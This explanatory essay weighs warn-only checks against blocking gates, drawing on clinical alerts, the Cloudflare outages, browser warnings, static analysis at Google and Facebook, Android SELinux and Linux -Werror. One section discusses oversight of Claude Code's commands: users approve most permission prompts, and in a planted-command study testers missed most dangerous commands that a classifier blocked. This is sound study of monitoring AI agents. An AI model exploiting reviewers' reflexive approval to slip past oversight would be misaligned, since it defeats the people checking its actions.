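*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) is a newer review of prescribing alerts of all kinds, most of which interrupt the clinician but don't necessarily block anything. Of its 69 studies, 58 reported better prescribing. Only 11 reported patient outcomes, and seven of these found a benefit. Most of the studies were of low quality, and those with weaker designs were more likely to find better prescribing. Fifty of the 56 studies without random assignment found it, compared with 8 of the 13 randomized trials. The review includes the warfarin trial and classes its delays as unintended consequences without a detrimental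 outcome.

Hard stops seem to work best where wrong blocks do little harm and the behaviour they target is common. One hospital blocked unnecessary tests for *C. difficile*, a bacterium that causes diarrhoea. It accounts for only 10–20% of diarrhoea among hospital patients, and the usual test can't tell an infected patient from one who merely carries the bacterium, so unneeded tests lead to wrong diagnoses and unneeded treatment. *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections* reports less unnecessary testing, a lower infection rate and no known harm from delayed tests. Some of the fall in infections must be due to fewer tests finding fewer cases, but many of the missing cases were probably never real infections. Waiting for a diarrhoea test is also usually less risky than waiting for a blood thinner.

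### When the gate itself breaks

A wrong block can come from a check that crashes or loses its data, as well as from one that misjudges an action. Someone must decide in advance what happens to the actions waiting for an answer when a check fails this way. A system that lets them all through *fails open*, and one that stops them all *fails closed*. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) treats the choice as a trade-off between security and reliability. Failing open leaves the system unprotected, possibly just when an attacker has found a way to crash the check, while failing closed wrongly blocks everybody because of one fault.

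Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, had such a fault on 18 November 2025. Part of its software scores how likely each request is to come from a bot, and website owners can use the score to block bots. The scoring model depends on a file listing the traits it looks for, which Cloudflare updates every few minutes. A change to a database's permissions filled this file with duplicates (Cloudflare, 2025). The software normally used about 60 traits and had a limit of 200, and it crashed when it received a file that exceeded the limit.

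On the newer version of Cloudflare's network software, requests that depended on the bot module failed, and visitors saw an error page. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so websites that blocked bots by score turned away large numbers of real visitors. Websites on the older version that did not use the score in their rules were unaffected. But a warn-only setting isn't complete protection, because a check in the path of the traffic can stop it by crashing, as happened on the newer version, whatever the website's owner does with the results.

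The first errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) puts the main failure at about two hours and ten minutes. It also concludes that when the bot module failed, the network should have let requests through with a rough classification instead of dropping traffic by default. This is clearly right for a bot filter, since a few hours of extra bots harm most websites less than a few hours without visitors.

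Failing open would have been wrong for Cloudflare Access, another product that broke that day, because it controls who can log in to companies' private applications. Most people who tried to log in got an error page, and none of them reached the application. They lost hours of work, but letting everyone in would have exposed those applications to strangers. Cloudflare's own security controls, which normally cause little disruption, also failed closed, in effect. They kept some engineers from the tools they needed for the repair, which lengthened the global outage.

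A second outage followed on 5 December, while Cloudflare was rushing to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in a popular web framework. The fault began with rules that were not blocking anything. According to Cloudflare (2025), its engineers test new firewall rules on live traffic before releasing them. They switched off the testing tool because it could not handle another change they were making, which exposed an old bug that made the firewall return errors. The bug affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic, for about 25 minutes.

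By May 2026, Cloudflare had changed its systems to reject a file they can't read and keep using the last one that worked, which it calls "fail stale". If there is no earlier file, each system fails open or closed, depending on which its engineers judged less harmful. The bot filter fails open. Cloudflare also releases most changes to these files gradually, so a bad file should affect only a small share of traffic before the system withdraws it.

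Outages matter more as a gate becomes more accurate. If the million agent actions in the example were spread evenly over a year, a three-hour failure that stopped everything would block about 340 of them, a small addition to 4,000 ordinary wrong blocks. A gate with 85% precision would make only about 15 wrong blocks a year, so the same failure would account for more than 95% of the harmless actions it stopped.

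## How people come to dismiss warnings

Before a team can decide whether to block, it needs to know how many flagged actions are harmful and how many of those harms the warning already prevents. To find out, someone has to examine the flags one by one. Counting what people did after each warning is much easier, so teams are most likely to know the *dismissal rate*, the share of warnings that people override, approve past or ignore.

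A check that should become a gate can have the same dismissal rate as one that shouldn't. For example, two teams might each run a scanner that flags 200 code changes, and the developers on each team might dismiss 180 of those flags.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 200 | 200 |
| Flagged changes that are harmful | 80 | 20 |
| Harmful changes that developers fix | 20 | 20 |
| Dismissal rate | 90% | 90% |
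| Blocking pays if one harm is worse than | 2 wrong blocks | never pays |

By the cost rule, team A has a good case for blocking because its developers ignore most of the real problems, while team B has no case because its developers already fix every harmful change the scanner finds. Someone who saw only the 90% would probably dismiss both scanners as noise.

Running a check as a warning can also change how often people dismiss it. If people pay less attention the more warnings they see, a scanner that warns for a year will collect dismissals that have little to do with the code. Those dismissals are then unreliable evidence for deciding whether to make the check blocking, which is the evidence the team started with warnings to gather.

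### How often people dismiss warnings

The largest sample comes from *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), which recorded how Chrome and Firefox users responded to 25.4 million security warnings, nearly all in May and June 2013. The users had agreed to share data and were browsing as usual. Each warning filled the page but let them continue.

Malware warnings cover sites that can infect a computer, and phishing warnings cover sites that trick people into giving away passwords. A certificate warning means the browser can't confirm it has reached the site the user asked for. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, but an expired or badly configured certificate sets off the same warning.

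| Warning | Dismissed in Firefox | Dismissed in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users heeded the malware and phishing warnings, which were almost always right. Users were far more likely to dismiss certificate warnings, which were often false alarms. The Firefox certificate figure is the least reliable in the table because it comes from fewer than 11,000 warnings in test versions of the browser.

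Chrome's 70% may be high partly because Chrome repeated the warning on every visit to a site, while Firefox could save a user's decision to accept the site's certificate. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who leaves one suspect site and visits another nine times. Those same two decisions produce a dismissal rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.

Doctors dismiss warnings more often than most browser users do. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers on alerts shown during prescribing and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of most kinds of alert. The rates have not fallen much since. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts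 and estimated an average override rate of 79.8%.

Many of these overrides were good decisions. In one study that van der Sijs and colleagues cite, reviewers agreed with 95.6% of doctors' decisions to override a valid alert. That study and two others found that patients came to harm after 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overrides. Two of the three checked whether the harm was preventable. One found preventable harm after 0.8% of overrides, and the other found none.

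*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports worse results for 24,849 drug interaction alerts in primary care. Clinicians overrode 60% of them, even though the system's designers had already removed many unimportant alerts. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged 68.2% appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. Across the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so a high override rate is a very poor measure of how many mistakes doctors are making.

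How much effort it takes to dismiss a warning also seems to matter. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital whose software flagged 123,914 prescriptions in 2024. The share of flagged prescriptions that were never issued was 1.0% when the software only notified the doctor, 54.2% when the doctor had to revise the prescription or give a reason, and 96.9% when the doctor had to revise it.

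These figures probably exaggerate the effect of the stronger levels, because the hospital did not assign the levels at random. Doctors withdrew 67.8% of prescriptions flagged for a wrong dose or frequency, but only 1.7% of those flagged because the drug did not suit the diagnosis. If the hospital used notices mainly for the second kind of error, doctors might have ignored those warnings at any level. The 52,146 notices stopped 517 prescriptions, but it is unclear from that count alone whether the rules were poor or doctors had stopped reading the notices.

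### Google's three attempts with FindBugs

FindBugs scans Java programs for patterns that usually indicate a mistake. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes how a small team tried three times to get Google's engineers to use it.

In 2006 the team began running FindBugs every night over all of Google's code and listing the results on a dashboard. The tool found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers looked at the dashboard, which was outside their normal work and mixed new problems with old ones.

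The team then sorted the new findings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important. In May 2009 Google held a week in which hundreds of engineers worked through FindBugs warnings. Of 9,473 warnings, they reviewed 3,954. They filed bug reports for 1,746 (44% of those reviewed) and fixed 640 (16%). The engineers agreed that many of the warnings described real bugs, but they left most of them unfixed because the bugs did not matter enough.

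Old code may be a poor place to look for serious bugs, because testing and review have already removed most of them. When Google surveyed developers about a set of checks, they said 74% of the problems flagged while they were compiling new code were real, compared with 21% of those flagged in code already in use.

In the third attempt, the team posted FindBugs results as comments during code review, while the author was still working on the change. Developers could suppress false alarms and hide low-confidence results. But the system sometimes reported old problems as new, and the filters caused different people to see different results. Developers lost confidence in the tool because of its effective false positives, the reports they chose not to act on. Google dropped the integration in 2011, when it replaced its review software. Its engineers later had more success with other checks, partly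 by clearing old problems first.

FindBugs could not block anything in any of these attempts, so they don't show how engineers would have responded to a gate. The 2009 results suggest that a gate with every rule turned on would have been a bad one, because it would have stopped people over thousands of problems that nobody wanted to fix. A gate limited to the rules behind the 640 fixes might have worked.

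### One dangerous command among routine ones

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. This is formally a block, because the agent waits for an answer. But Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, so in practice they work much like warnings that take a keypress to dismiss.

Many users go further and dismiss prompts in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

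In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on how well people review the permission prompts they see. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run that command, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what the study measured.

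Anthropic also gave the same commands to its blocking classifier. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Adding human review to the classifier would have stopped only six more commands. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

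Anthropic tested its own product and published the result in the announcement that made the classifier the default. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would have caught all of them.

The testers were probably less careful than they would be at work, because they had no code of their own to lose and were being paid to finish a task. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier laboratory study of browser warnings in which 46% of participants said they had continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to complete the task. In laboratory studies of Firefox's certificate warning, 55% to 80% of people dismissed it, compared with 33% in normal use, although the wording had changed in between. Real users of Claude Code may therefore catch more than 13.6%, but they would have to catch more than six times as many as the testers did to match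 the classifier. A real mistake by an agent may also be harder to spot than a command chosen because it was clearly dangerous.

### Why the approval rate can't measure attention

Anthropic thinks a 97% approval rate suggests that many users approve by reflex. The tester study supports this, but the approval rate alone does not, because careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe.

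Suppose that 10 of 10,000 prompts are dangerous. A careful user refuses all 10, along with 290 harmless commands that would edit the wrong file or take too long, and so approves 97.0% of prompts. A user who refuses the same 290 but never notices danger approves 97.1%. The difference between catching every dangerous prompt and catching none can change the approval rate by no more than the share of prompts that are dangerous, here 0.1 percentage points. Ordinary variation between projects would hide a difference that small.

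Reviewing approvals afterwards doesn't reveal much about whether users read the prompts. Experts can judge whether an override was right, as they did in the studies of drug alerts, but approving a harmless command is right whether or not the user read it. Only responses to dangerous commands distinguish a user who reads the prompts from one who doesn't, and an expert would have to go through about 10,000 prompts to find 10 dangerous commands.

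Planted test cases avoid this problem because the people running the test know the right answers in advance and can make dangerous cases as common as they need. The number of cases required depends on what they want to find out. With 1,053 cases, the testers' 13.6% has a sampling error of about two percentage points as an estimate for similar people in that setting. Twenty cases would be enough to distinguish a team that catches most dangerous commands from one that catches one in seven, but not to detect a modest decline.

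The same method works for a warn-only code scanner. A team can slip a known security hole into a proposed change, make sure the change can't be released, and see whether the developer acts on the warning. This directly estimates *h*, the chance that a warning alone stops the harm. If the planted problems are more obvious than real ones, the estimate will be too high. People may also read more carefully once they learn that some cases are planted, which makes the measurement unreliable but may make them safer.

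### Habituation or reasonable refusal

People might dismiss warnings because they pay less attention to them after seeing them repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. They might also have sensibly decided that most warnings are not worth their time. A team can treat habituation by showing fewer warnings or changing how they look, but people who have good reason to dismiss warnings will keep doing so until the warnings become more useful.

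*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) argues that ignoring security advice can be reasonable. Advice is worth following only if the effort it takes each year is less than the expected harm it prevents. If an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim loses 10 hours, even advice that prevented the attack completely would have to take less than one second a day to be worthwhile. Herley found no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved anyone from harm, since fraudulent sites rarely used certificates, and concluded that practically all such warnings were false alarms.

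The same reasoning applies to an agent's commands. If it takes five seconds to read a command properly and one in 10,000 is dangerous, a user who never misses one spends about 14 hours reading for each danger caught. That time is easily worth spending to protect a company's production database, but not a folder of scratch files. The calculation also depends on who bears the harm. Herley points out that banks usually refund fraud, so their customers have little to gain from being careful. Similarly, an employee may lose little by approving a command that deletes the company's data, so skipping the check can be reasonable for the employee but bad for the company.

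Several findings fit Herley's account. Browser users mostly heeded the warnings that were nearly always right. At one teaching hospital that van der Sijs and colleagues describe, doctors overrode 27% of serious overdose alerts but 85% of serious interaction alerts, so they had not simply stopped reading. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) propose this kind of comparison as a test for *alert fatigue*, a decline in attention as warnings multiply. If people had alert fatigue, they would dismiss every type of alert at a similar rate. The team also found that the term is used loosely. Only one of the 22 systematic reviews they examined defined a way to measure it.

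They recommend looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from a known starting point. The testers' decline from 17% to 5% comes close to this and is the best evidence here for habituation. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different stages. If the fastest clickers were also the most likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the fall reflects differences between testers. Reading less carefully after 50 harmless prompts is also reasonable, because they are evidence that the next one will be harmless too.

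The testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session, so habituation during the session can't explain those misses. They may have brought the habit from their own work, trusted the agent, or cared little about what happened to a test environment.

Chrome users dismissed the most common certificate error 81.8% of the time and expired-certificate errors 57.4% of the time, and they dismissed the common error faster. Akhawe and Felt read this as a sign of fatigue, but users may have learned that the common error is usually harmless on the sites they visit. In hospitals, one study found that override rates rose from about 50% to 75% over five years, which fits either explanation.

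The design of a warning also affects whether users heed it, which is harder to explain if they are purely reasonable. Google redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to make the safe choice stand out visually. In a field experiment, the new design raised the share of users who heeded the warning by nearly 30 percentage points, and after its release the share rose from 37% to 62%. The risk behind the warning had not changed, so users can't have been responding to it alone. Some of the improvement may have come from novelty. Because many certificate warnings are false alarms, some of the extra users who turned back were avoiding harmless sites.

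Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of single commands. So people do read and object to some requests in the same product. Plans are both rarer than commands and more worth reading, so the contrast doesn't settle why the rates differ. Users probably reject many plans because they want the work done differently, not because they see a danger.

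Both explanations seem true, and they reinforce each other. People learn from experience that a type of warning is usually wrong, then stop looking closely enough to notice when it is right. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms in hospitals can make overriding a habit that carries over to alerts about real danger. People who stop reading warnings may have had good reason to, but they will approve a dangerous command along with the rest.

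### When dismissals count against the check

Whoever decides whether to make a check blocking often has to judge it by these dismissals. Google's rule for code review comments is that fewer than 10% of a check's reports should be effective false positives, a limit that Sadowski chose somewhat arbitrarily but that seemed to keep developers satisfied. The rule is sensible for advice that developers are free to ignore, but it would be a misleading test of whether a check should block, because a correct warning that a busy developer skips counts the same as a wrong one. A check for serious but unfamiliar problems could fail the test because developers didn't understand it.

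Hospitals face a similar decision with higher stakes. Van der Sijs and colleagues warn that a high override rate may lead a hospital to turn off a whole group of alerts, including relevant ones. They also mention a proposal, made without a stated reason, that clinicians should override no more than 40% of alerts. Nearly every alert system in their review would fail that standard, including the one whose doctors were right to override 95.6% of the time.

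Anthropic, by contrast, took a 97% dismissal rate as a sign that the reviewers were failing, and gave the decision to a classifier that blocks. It could defend this choice because it had planted dangerous commands and counted how many the reviewers missed. Without that test, someone could have used the same 97% to argue that the prompts were pointless and that Claude Code should stop showing them.

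Van der Sijs and colleagues recommend asking doctors to explain why they dismiss alerts, partly because it makes them think again. But O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the most common explanations, such as "Will monitor", gave little insight into whether doctors were tired of alerts.

A team can get better evidence by checking a random sample of flags itself, including ones developers dismissed, before habits form. If team A had checked 100 of its 200 flags by hand, it would have estimated its scanner's precision at roughly 30% to 50%, well above team B's 10%. Planting a few dozen problems would then have shown that its developers were missing most of the harmful changes.

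## Existing violations and how teams clear them

Existing violations can keep a team from turning on blocking even after it has tested its scanner and found it accurate. Suppose a file has contained 40 violations for years. On Monday a developer edits one line of it, and the build passes with 40 warnings. If someone switches the check from warn-only to blocking that night, another small edit to the file on Tuesday fails the build, although neither edit added a violation. If the check covers the whole project, people who have never opened the file can't release their work either, and the quickest fix is to switch the check back to warn-only.

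The obstacle is the *backlog*, the violations that already exist when a check is about to start blocking. A more accurate check wouldn't help, because all 40 flags may be correct.

### How the backlog grows

In an invented example, programmers introduce 200 new violations a month and fix 30% of them after seeing the warnings, leaving 140 in the code. If the backlog starts at zero, it reaches 1,680 violations after one year and 3,360 after two. If each fix takes half an hour, a team that switches to blocking after one month needs 70 hours to clear the backlog first, while a team that waits two years needs 1,680 hours, or about a year's work for one person.

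A gate on new code alone holds the backlog still, because developers then have to fix all 200 new violations.

| | Backlog after 12 months | Backlog after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Warn-only, 30% of new violations fixed | 1,680 | 3,360 |
| Warn-only, 70% of new violations fixed | 720 | 1,440 |
| Warn-only for 12 months, then a gate on new code | 1,680 | 1,680 |

The gate also makes it easier to catch up. To clear 3,360 old violations within a year, a team with the gate has to fix 280 a month. A team that still only warns has to fix 420, because another 140 are added every month.

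The example leaves out violations that disappear when programmers delete or rewrite old code. If such changes removed 3% of the backlog each month, the backlog would still reach about 2,420 after two years and keep growing until it leveled off near 4,700.

In the mailing-list thread *Linux 5.15*, Jones (2021) recalls cutting a set of optional compiler warnings in the Linux kernel from about 18,000 to about 2,000. But some groups of kernel developers added tens more with every release, and the job "became perpetual". These warnings are off by default, so most contributors never see them and nothing stops new ones.

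### Fixing everything first

Google clears the backlog of existing violations before a check blocks anyone. Its engineers began doing this for C++ while the company was failing to introduce the FindBugs scanner, and then built a similar tool for Java called Error Prone.

The first Error Prone check looked for swapped arguments in a common safety test. Programmers write `checkNotNull(uid, "uid was null")` to make sure the value `uid` isn't missing. If they put the message first, the program tests whether the message is missing, which it never is, so the test always passes.

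Sadowski and colleagues describe how the team turned this check into a compiler error. They ran the check over the whole codebase, using many machines in parallel, and it suggested a fix for every instance it found. Another tool split the resulting enormous edit into small ones that each affected a single project, tested each one, and sent it to the code's owners. Once the owners had approved all the edits, the team enabled the error, and any new instance would then break the build of the person who added it.

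Google surveyed developers who had received such fixes, and 57% were happy to have them, 41% were neutral and 2% were negative. The developers only had to review a finished fix, which takes much less effort than responding to a warning.

Google's engineers set a high bar for these checks, because a broken build is a serious interruption:

- Developers can easily understand the message.
- The fix is clear and easy, and ideally a program can make it.
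- The check produces no effective false positives, which for a compiler error means that it never stops correct code from building.
- The problem affects whether the program works correctly, and is not a matter of style.

The check must also be fast. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues (2015), in *Tricorder*, put the limit at 5% of extra compiling time.

These conditions favour problems that are easy to detect and fix, which aren't necessarily the most harmful ones. Some mistakes are serious enough to deserve a compiler error, but fixing them means restructuring the program, and nobody can do that by hand across billions of lines of code. Google reports those mistakes as comments in code review, so whether a check becomes a gate there depends partly on how easily its existing violations can be fixed.

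Cleaning up old code also has risks. Google gives the example of a warning about "dead" code, which no other part of the program uses. A developer might silence the warning by adding a call to that code, which would cause untested instructions to run. *The Unexplored Terrain of Compiler Warnings* (Kudrjavets, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) quotes the developers of SQLite, a widely used database program, as finding that their efforts to remove warnings had introduced more bugs than static analysis had ever found. SQLite's developers test their code unusually heavily, so there may have been few bugs left for a scanner to find. Still, a team with thousands of old violations in working code has a reason to leave some of them alone.

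### Blocking only new violations

A *baseline* is a recorded list of existing violations that a gate allows while it blocks new ones. A team can start blocking on the day it makes the list, however large the backlog is. In the example above, a team could record its 3,360 violations and block any new ones.

Steven Rostedt, a Linux kernel developer, uses a tool that lists the warnings the kernel currently produces, then tests his changes and fails if they cause any others. He runs it before sending his work to Linus Torvalds, who leads the project. He still gets reports of warnings that appear only with settings he didn't test.

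An old violation is hard to recognise after the code around it has changed. If the baseline identified violations by line number, adding one line at the top of a file would shift all the old violations below it and make them look new. Developers would then face the whole backlog again, and the check would wrongly block their changes. FindBugs had the same problem in Google's code reviews.

Infer, a scanner built at Facebook, avoids most of these mistakes by giving each problem a fingerprint. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) says that the fingerprint combines the bug type with the parts of the error message that don't depend on the bug's location. Infer compares the code before and after a change and normally reports only the problems that the change introduced.

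Tricorder, which shows scanner results in Google's code reviews, by default displays most findings only on lines the author has edited. This is simpler than keeping a list of existing violations, but a change can also cause a problem on a line that nobody touched. If a developer deletes the only code that uses a variable, the unedited line that created the variable becomes useless. Google therefore shows warnings about unused variables on every line.

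Teams can also exempt a whole type of warning, which is cruder than a baseline because a baseline exempts only particular violations. Compilers, for example, can treat all warnings as errors except the types on a list. This is easy to set up, but it lets through new violations of those types along with the old ones.

With a baseline, the old problems remain until someone chooses to fix them. That is often acceptable, since the worst faults in code that has run for years have usually surfaced already. Security holes are an exception, because an attacker can use an old one as easily as a new one. Google generally ignores existing problems in working code unless they are particularly important, as security problems can be.

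### Enforcing one part at a time

A team can also start blocking only in the parts of the system that are ready. Google lets individual projects do this. Some teams require a change to pass certain scanner checks before it can enter the shared code, so a new project can adopt stricter rules than one with years of old code. According to Sadowski and colleagues, the teams that ask for this usually have very specialised checks with no false positives.

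Android moved from warnings to blocking in stages with SELinux, a security system that limits what each running program can do. Each program gets a label, called a domain, and a policy lists what programs in that domain may do. In permissive mode, SELinux only logs actions the policy doesn't allow. In enforcing mode, it also blocks them. Developers can leave a single domain permissive while the rest of the phone is enforcing.

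The Android Open Source Project describes three steps:

| Android version | What SELinux did |
|---|---|
| 4.3 | Logged violations but blocked nothing |
| 4.4 | Enforced the policy for a limited set of crucial domains, such as the programs that install apps and manage storage |
| 5.0 | Enforced the policy for everything, more than 60 domains |

The first two steps came quickly. In a presentation on bringing SELinux to Android, Smalley (2014) dates version 4.3 to July 2013 and the next release to 31 October. Samsung enforced SELinux sooner than Google did, in its own 4.3 update for the Galaxy S4 phone that October.

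Starting with a few domains limited the damage a policy mistake could do. If the policy for one domain had left out something a program needed, only that program would have failed, and developers could have made its domain permissive again while still enforcing the policy in the others.

The backlog on a phone also differs from the backlog in a codebase because many of the logged violations are legitimate actions that whoever wrote the policy forgot to allow. The remedy is often to change the policy, not the program, and the Android project tells developers to use the logs to refine both the policy and the program before enforcing. Like website owners with content policies, developers may be tempted to clear the log by permitting almost everything, which leaves the phone in enforcing mode but blocking very little. For this reason, Android's developers tightened the policy after version 5.0,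 first in 6.0 and again in 7.0.

The project's own history is good evidence that a very large system can move from warning to blocking within a few releases. It can't show how much the gradual approach helped, because it doesn't include how many violations the permissive release logged or how many apps and phones the later releases broke.

### Catching problems while the author is still at work

All these methods deal with an existing backlog. A warning can also slow the backlog's growth if it reaches developers when they are most likely to act on it.

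Facebook's engineers first ran Infer every night on the company's entire Android codebase. They reviewed the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 problems to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The developers fixed almost none of them, even though the engineers believed that fewer than 20% of Infer's reports were false alarms.

The engineers then set Infer to run whenever a developer submitted a change for review and to post its findings as comments on that change. The fix rate rose to over 70%. Distefano and colleagues say the analysis and its false-positive rate had not changed.

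Facebook's developers gave two explanations. A report that arrives the next day makes them stop their current work and recall how other code works, whereas during review they already have that code in mind. A comment on a change also nearly always reaches the right person, while the nightly reports often went to someone who had nothing to do with the problem. The person who had caused it might even have left the company.

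Timing wasn't the only thing that changed, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. The nightly run covered old code as well as new, and any serious bugs in the old code had probably already been found. The comments also appeared where a colleague could see whether the author had ignored them. The first group had only 20 to 30 problems, so the exact rate is uncertain, but a rise from almost zero to over 70% is too large to be chance.

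Google's surveys support the same conclusion. The developers who told Google that problems in new code were more often real also rated 6% of those problems as critical, compared with none in old code. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues describe an earlier survey in which developers were twice as likely to consider an error significant if the compiler had stopped them because of it. As at Facebook, the two groups were looking at different code, so the surveys can't isolate the effect of reporting a problem early.

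### When a good warning weakens the case for a gate

The rise in Infer's fix rate also weakens the case for blocking. Suppose that 20 of every 100 reports are false alarms and that developers fix 70 of the 80 real problems. A gate would catch the remaining 10 but also make 20 wrong blocks, so it is worthwhile only if one harm is worse than two wrong blocks. When developers ignored every report, a gate would have caught all 80 problems with the same 20 wrong blocks. The threshold was then eight times lower, so a gate would have been worthwhile even if a harm was only a quarter as bad as a wrong block.

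A check may stay warn-only because its warnings already get problems fixed. Infer's comments had led to more than 100,000 fixes by 2019. In the invented example, a 70% fix rate would leave a backlog of 1,440 after two years instead of 3,360, though the backlog would still be growing.

At Google, warnings have even shrunk a backlog. One C++ check finds a harmless but unnecessary piece of code, and instances in the codebase fell sharply after Tricorder began showing its warnings in code reviews. Developers stopped writing the pattern and removed old examples elsewhere. For other checks, mostly those with more complicated fixes, the number of instances only levelled off, which is about what a gate on new code would have achieved.

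Warnings that appear as comments in Google's code reviews are stronger than ordinary warnings. A change's author can ignore them, but a reviewer can click "Please fix" on any of them, and reviewers usually withhold approval until the author has dealt with their requests. In effect, the reviewer decides case by case whether a warning should block the change.

This human judgement lets Google keep the looser 10% limit on effective false positives for these checks. The Tricorder team measures the rate by dividing clicks on "Not useful" by total clicks on "Not useful", "Please fix" and "Apply fix". In 2015, a rate of 10% put a check on probation, and the team could turn it off if the rate passed 25%. By 2018, the team was disabling checks above 10% until their authors had improved them.

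The "Not useful" click rate is a weak measure of effective false positives, which include every report that a developer silently ignores. On an average day in the 2015 study, Tricorder produced 93,000 findings, of which 716 got a "Please fix" click from reviewers and 48 got a "Not useful" click. Most of the others were on unedited lines and never appeared in a review. Developers fixed some of the rest before a reviewer saw them and ignored others, but Google couldn't tell how many of each. A low "Not useful" rate shows that a check doesn't annoy people much, but a check could have a low rate even if most people skip its comments.

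Findings from Facebook's security scanner, Zoncolan, can go to a security engineer on call, who decides whether to raise them with the code's author. Facebook accepts more false alarms from this scanner because missed security bugs can do serious harm and a specialist filters the results. Over 80% of Zoncolan's reports led to some action.

### The Linux kernel, where nobody controls the compiler

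Engineers at Google and Facebook wrote these accounts about tools they had built. The engineers are open about their early failures, but each account ends in success, and a company that tried the same methods and gave up would have less reason to publish. Google also has advantages most organisations lack. Nearly all its code is in one repository, and all its developers use the same build system, so one team can find every violation, propose a fix for each and choose the compiler. Sadowski and colleagues also credit a culture in which owners usually approve changes to old code.

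In their industry experience, Kudrjavets and colleagues rarely see projects that let compiler warnings fail the build. They think making warnings fail the build takes a great deal of time unless a project has done so from the start, because an older project may have tens of thousands of warnings to examine. The rarity is their impression rather than a count, but a backlog that large would help explain it.

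The Linux kernel is a useful test because its developers work for many employers and build it with many compilers, for many types of processor. In September 2021, Torvalds made the compiler treat every warning as an error by default, though anyone with an unusual compiler could turn the setting off. In *Enable '-Werror' by default for all kernel builds*, Torvalds (2021) explains that he had long kept his own copy free of warnings, but that automated test systems elsewhere didn't necessarily report them.

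There was no warning period and no public discussion first. Guenter Roeck, who regularly tests the kernel on many types of processor, soon reported that 64 of his 153 builds had failed. Torvalds replied that this "sadly proves the point". The version he tested was clean because he had insisted on it, he said, and other versions weren't.

The next day a Google engineer asked Torvalds to undo the change. Desaulniers (2021), in *Revert "Enable '-Werror' by default for all kernel builds"*, writes that nearly all his team's automated tests were now failing. He argues that blocking on warnings works well when code starts with none and the compiler never changes, and that neither was true of the kernel. His team had been fixing warnings for years and hadn't finished. Torvalds refused. He saw the thousands of warnings as the reason for the change, because warnings that don't block anything "stay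 around forever".

Marco Elver, another Google engineer, objected that the gate was stopping kernel testing. He ran a system that searches for serious bugs by feeding unexpected inputs to a running kernel. The system needs a working kernel, so a single warning about an unused variable in one obscure component could halt the testing of everything else. Under the cost rule, a wrong block did serious harm there but does little on builds that only check whether the code compiles.

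Elver (2021), in *Only default to -Werror if COMPILE_TEST*, therefore proposed making -Werror the default only for COMPILE_TEST builds, where it would do less damage. Torvalds, who had refused to abandon the gate, called the idea reasonable four minutes after Elver posted it.

By 12 September only 10 of Roeck's 153 builds were failing. Part of this improvement must have come from the softer default, which exempted ordinary builds from the rule, so the drop in failures doesn't measure how much code people had fixed. The 10 were all test builds to which the rule still applied, and 100 of their 135 errors were on two types of processor. Roeck (2021) feared that new failures would pile up faster than developers could fix the existing ones, and considered turning the setting off in his own tests.

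On 11 October, five weeks after the switch, Roeck reported that all 153 builds passed. When version 5.15 came out on 31 October, Torvalds wrote that the "pain" had calmed down fairly quickly. One build failed that day because the name "5.15.0" was short enough to trigger a warning that had appeared with short version numbers since version 5.0. Roeck couldn't see anything wrong with the code. Since a warning failed the build, he must still have been testing with the gate on.

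The kernel project, which lacks Google's central control, cleared its backlog in weeks, at least for the builds that Roeck tests, after years in which warnings alone had failed to clear it. Torvalds decides what enters the official kernel, but he couldn't choose other people's compilers, and most of the softening was for the benefit of those people. Organisations that choose their own compiler had less trouble. Google's Pixel phone team had been treating kernel warnings as errors for years, and every build of Chrome OS, Google's laptop system, did the same.

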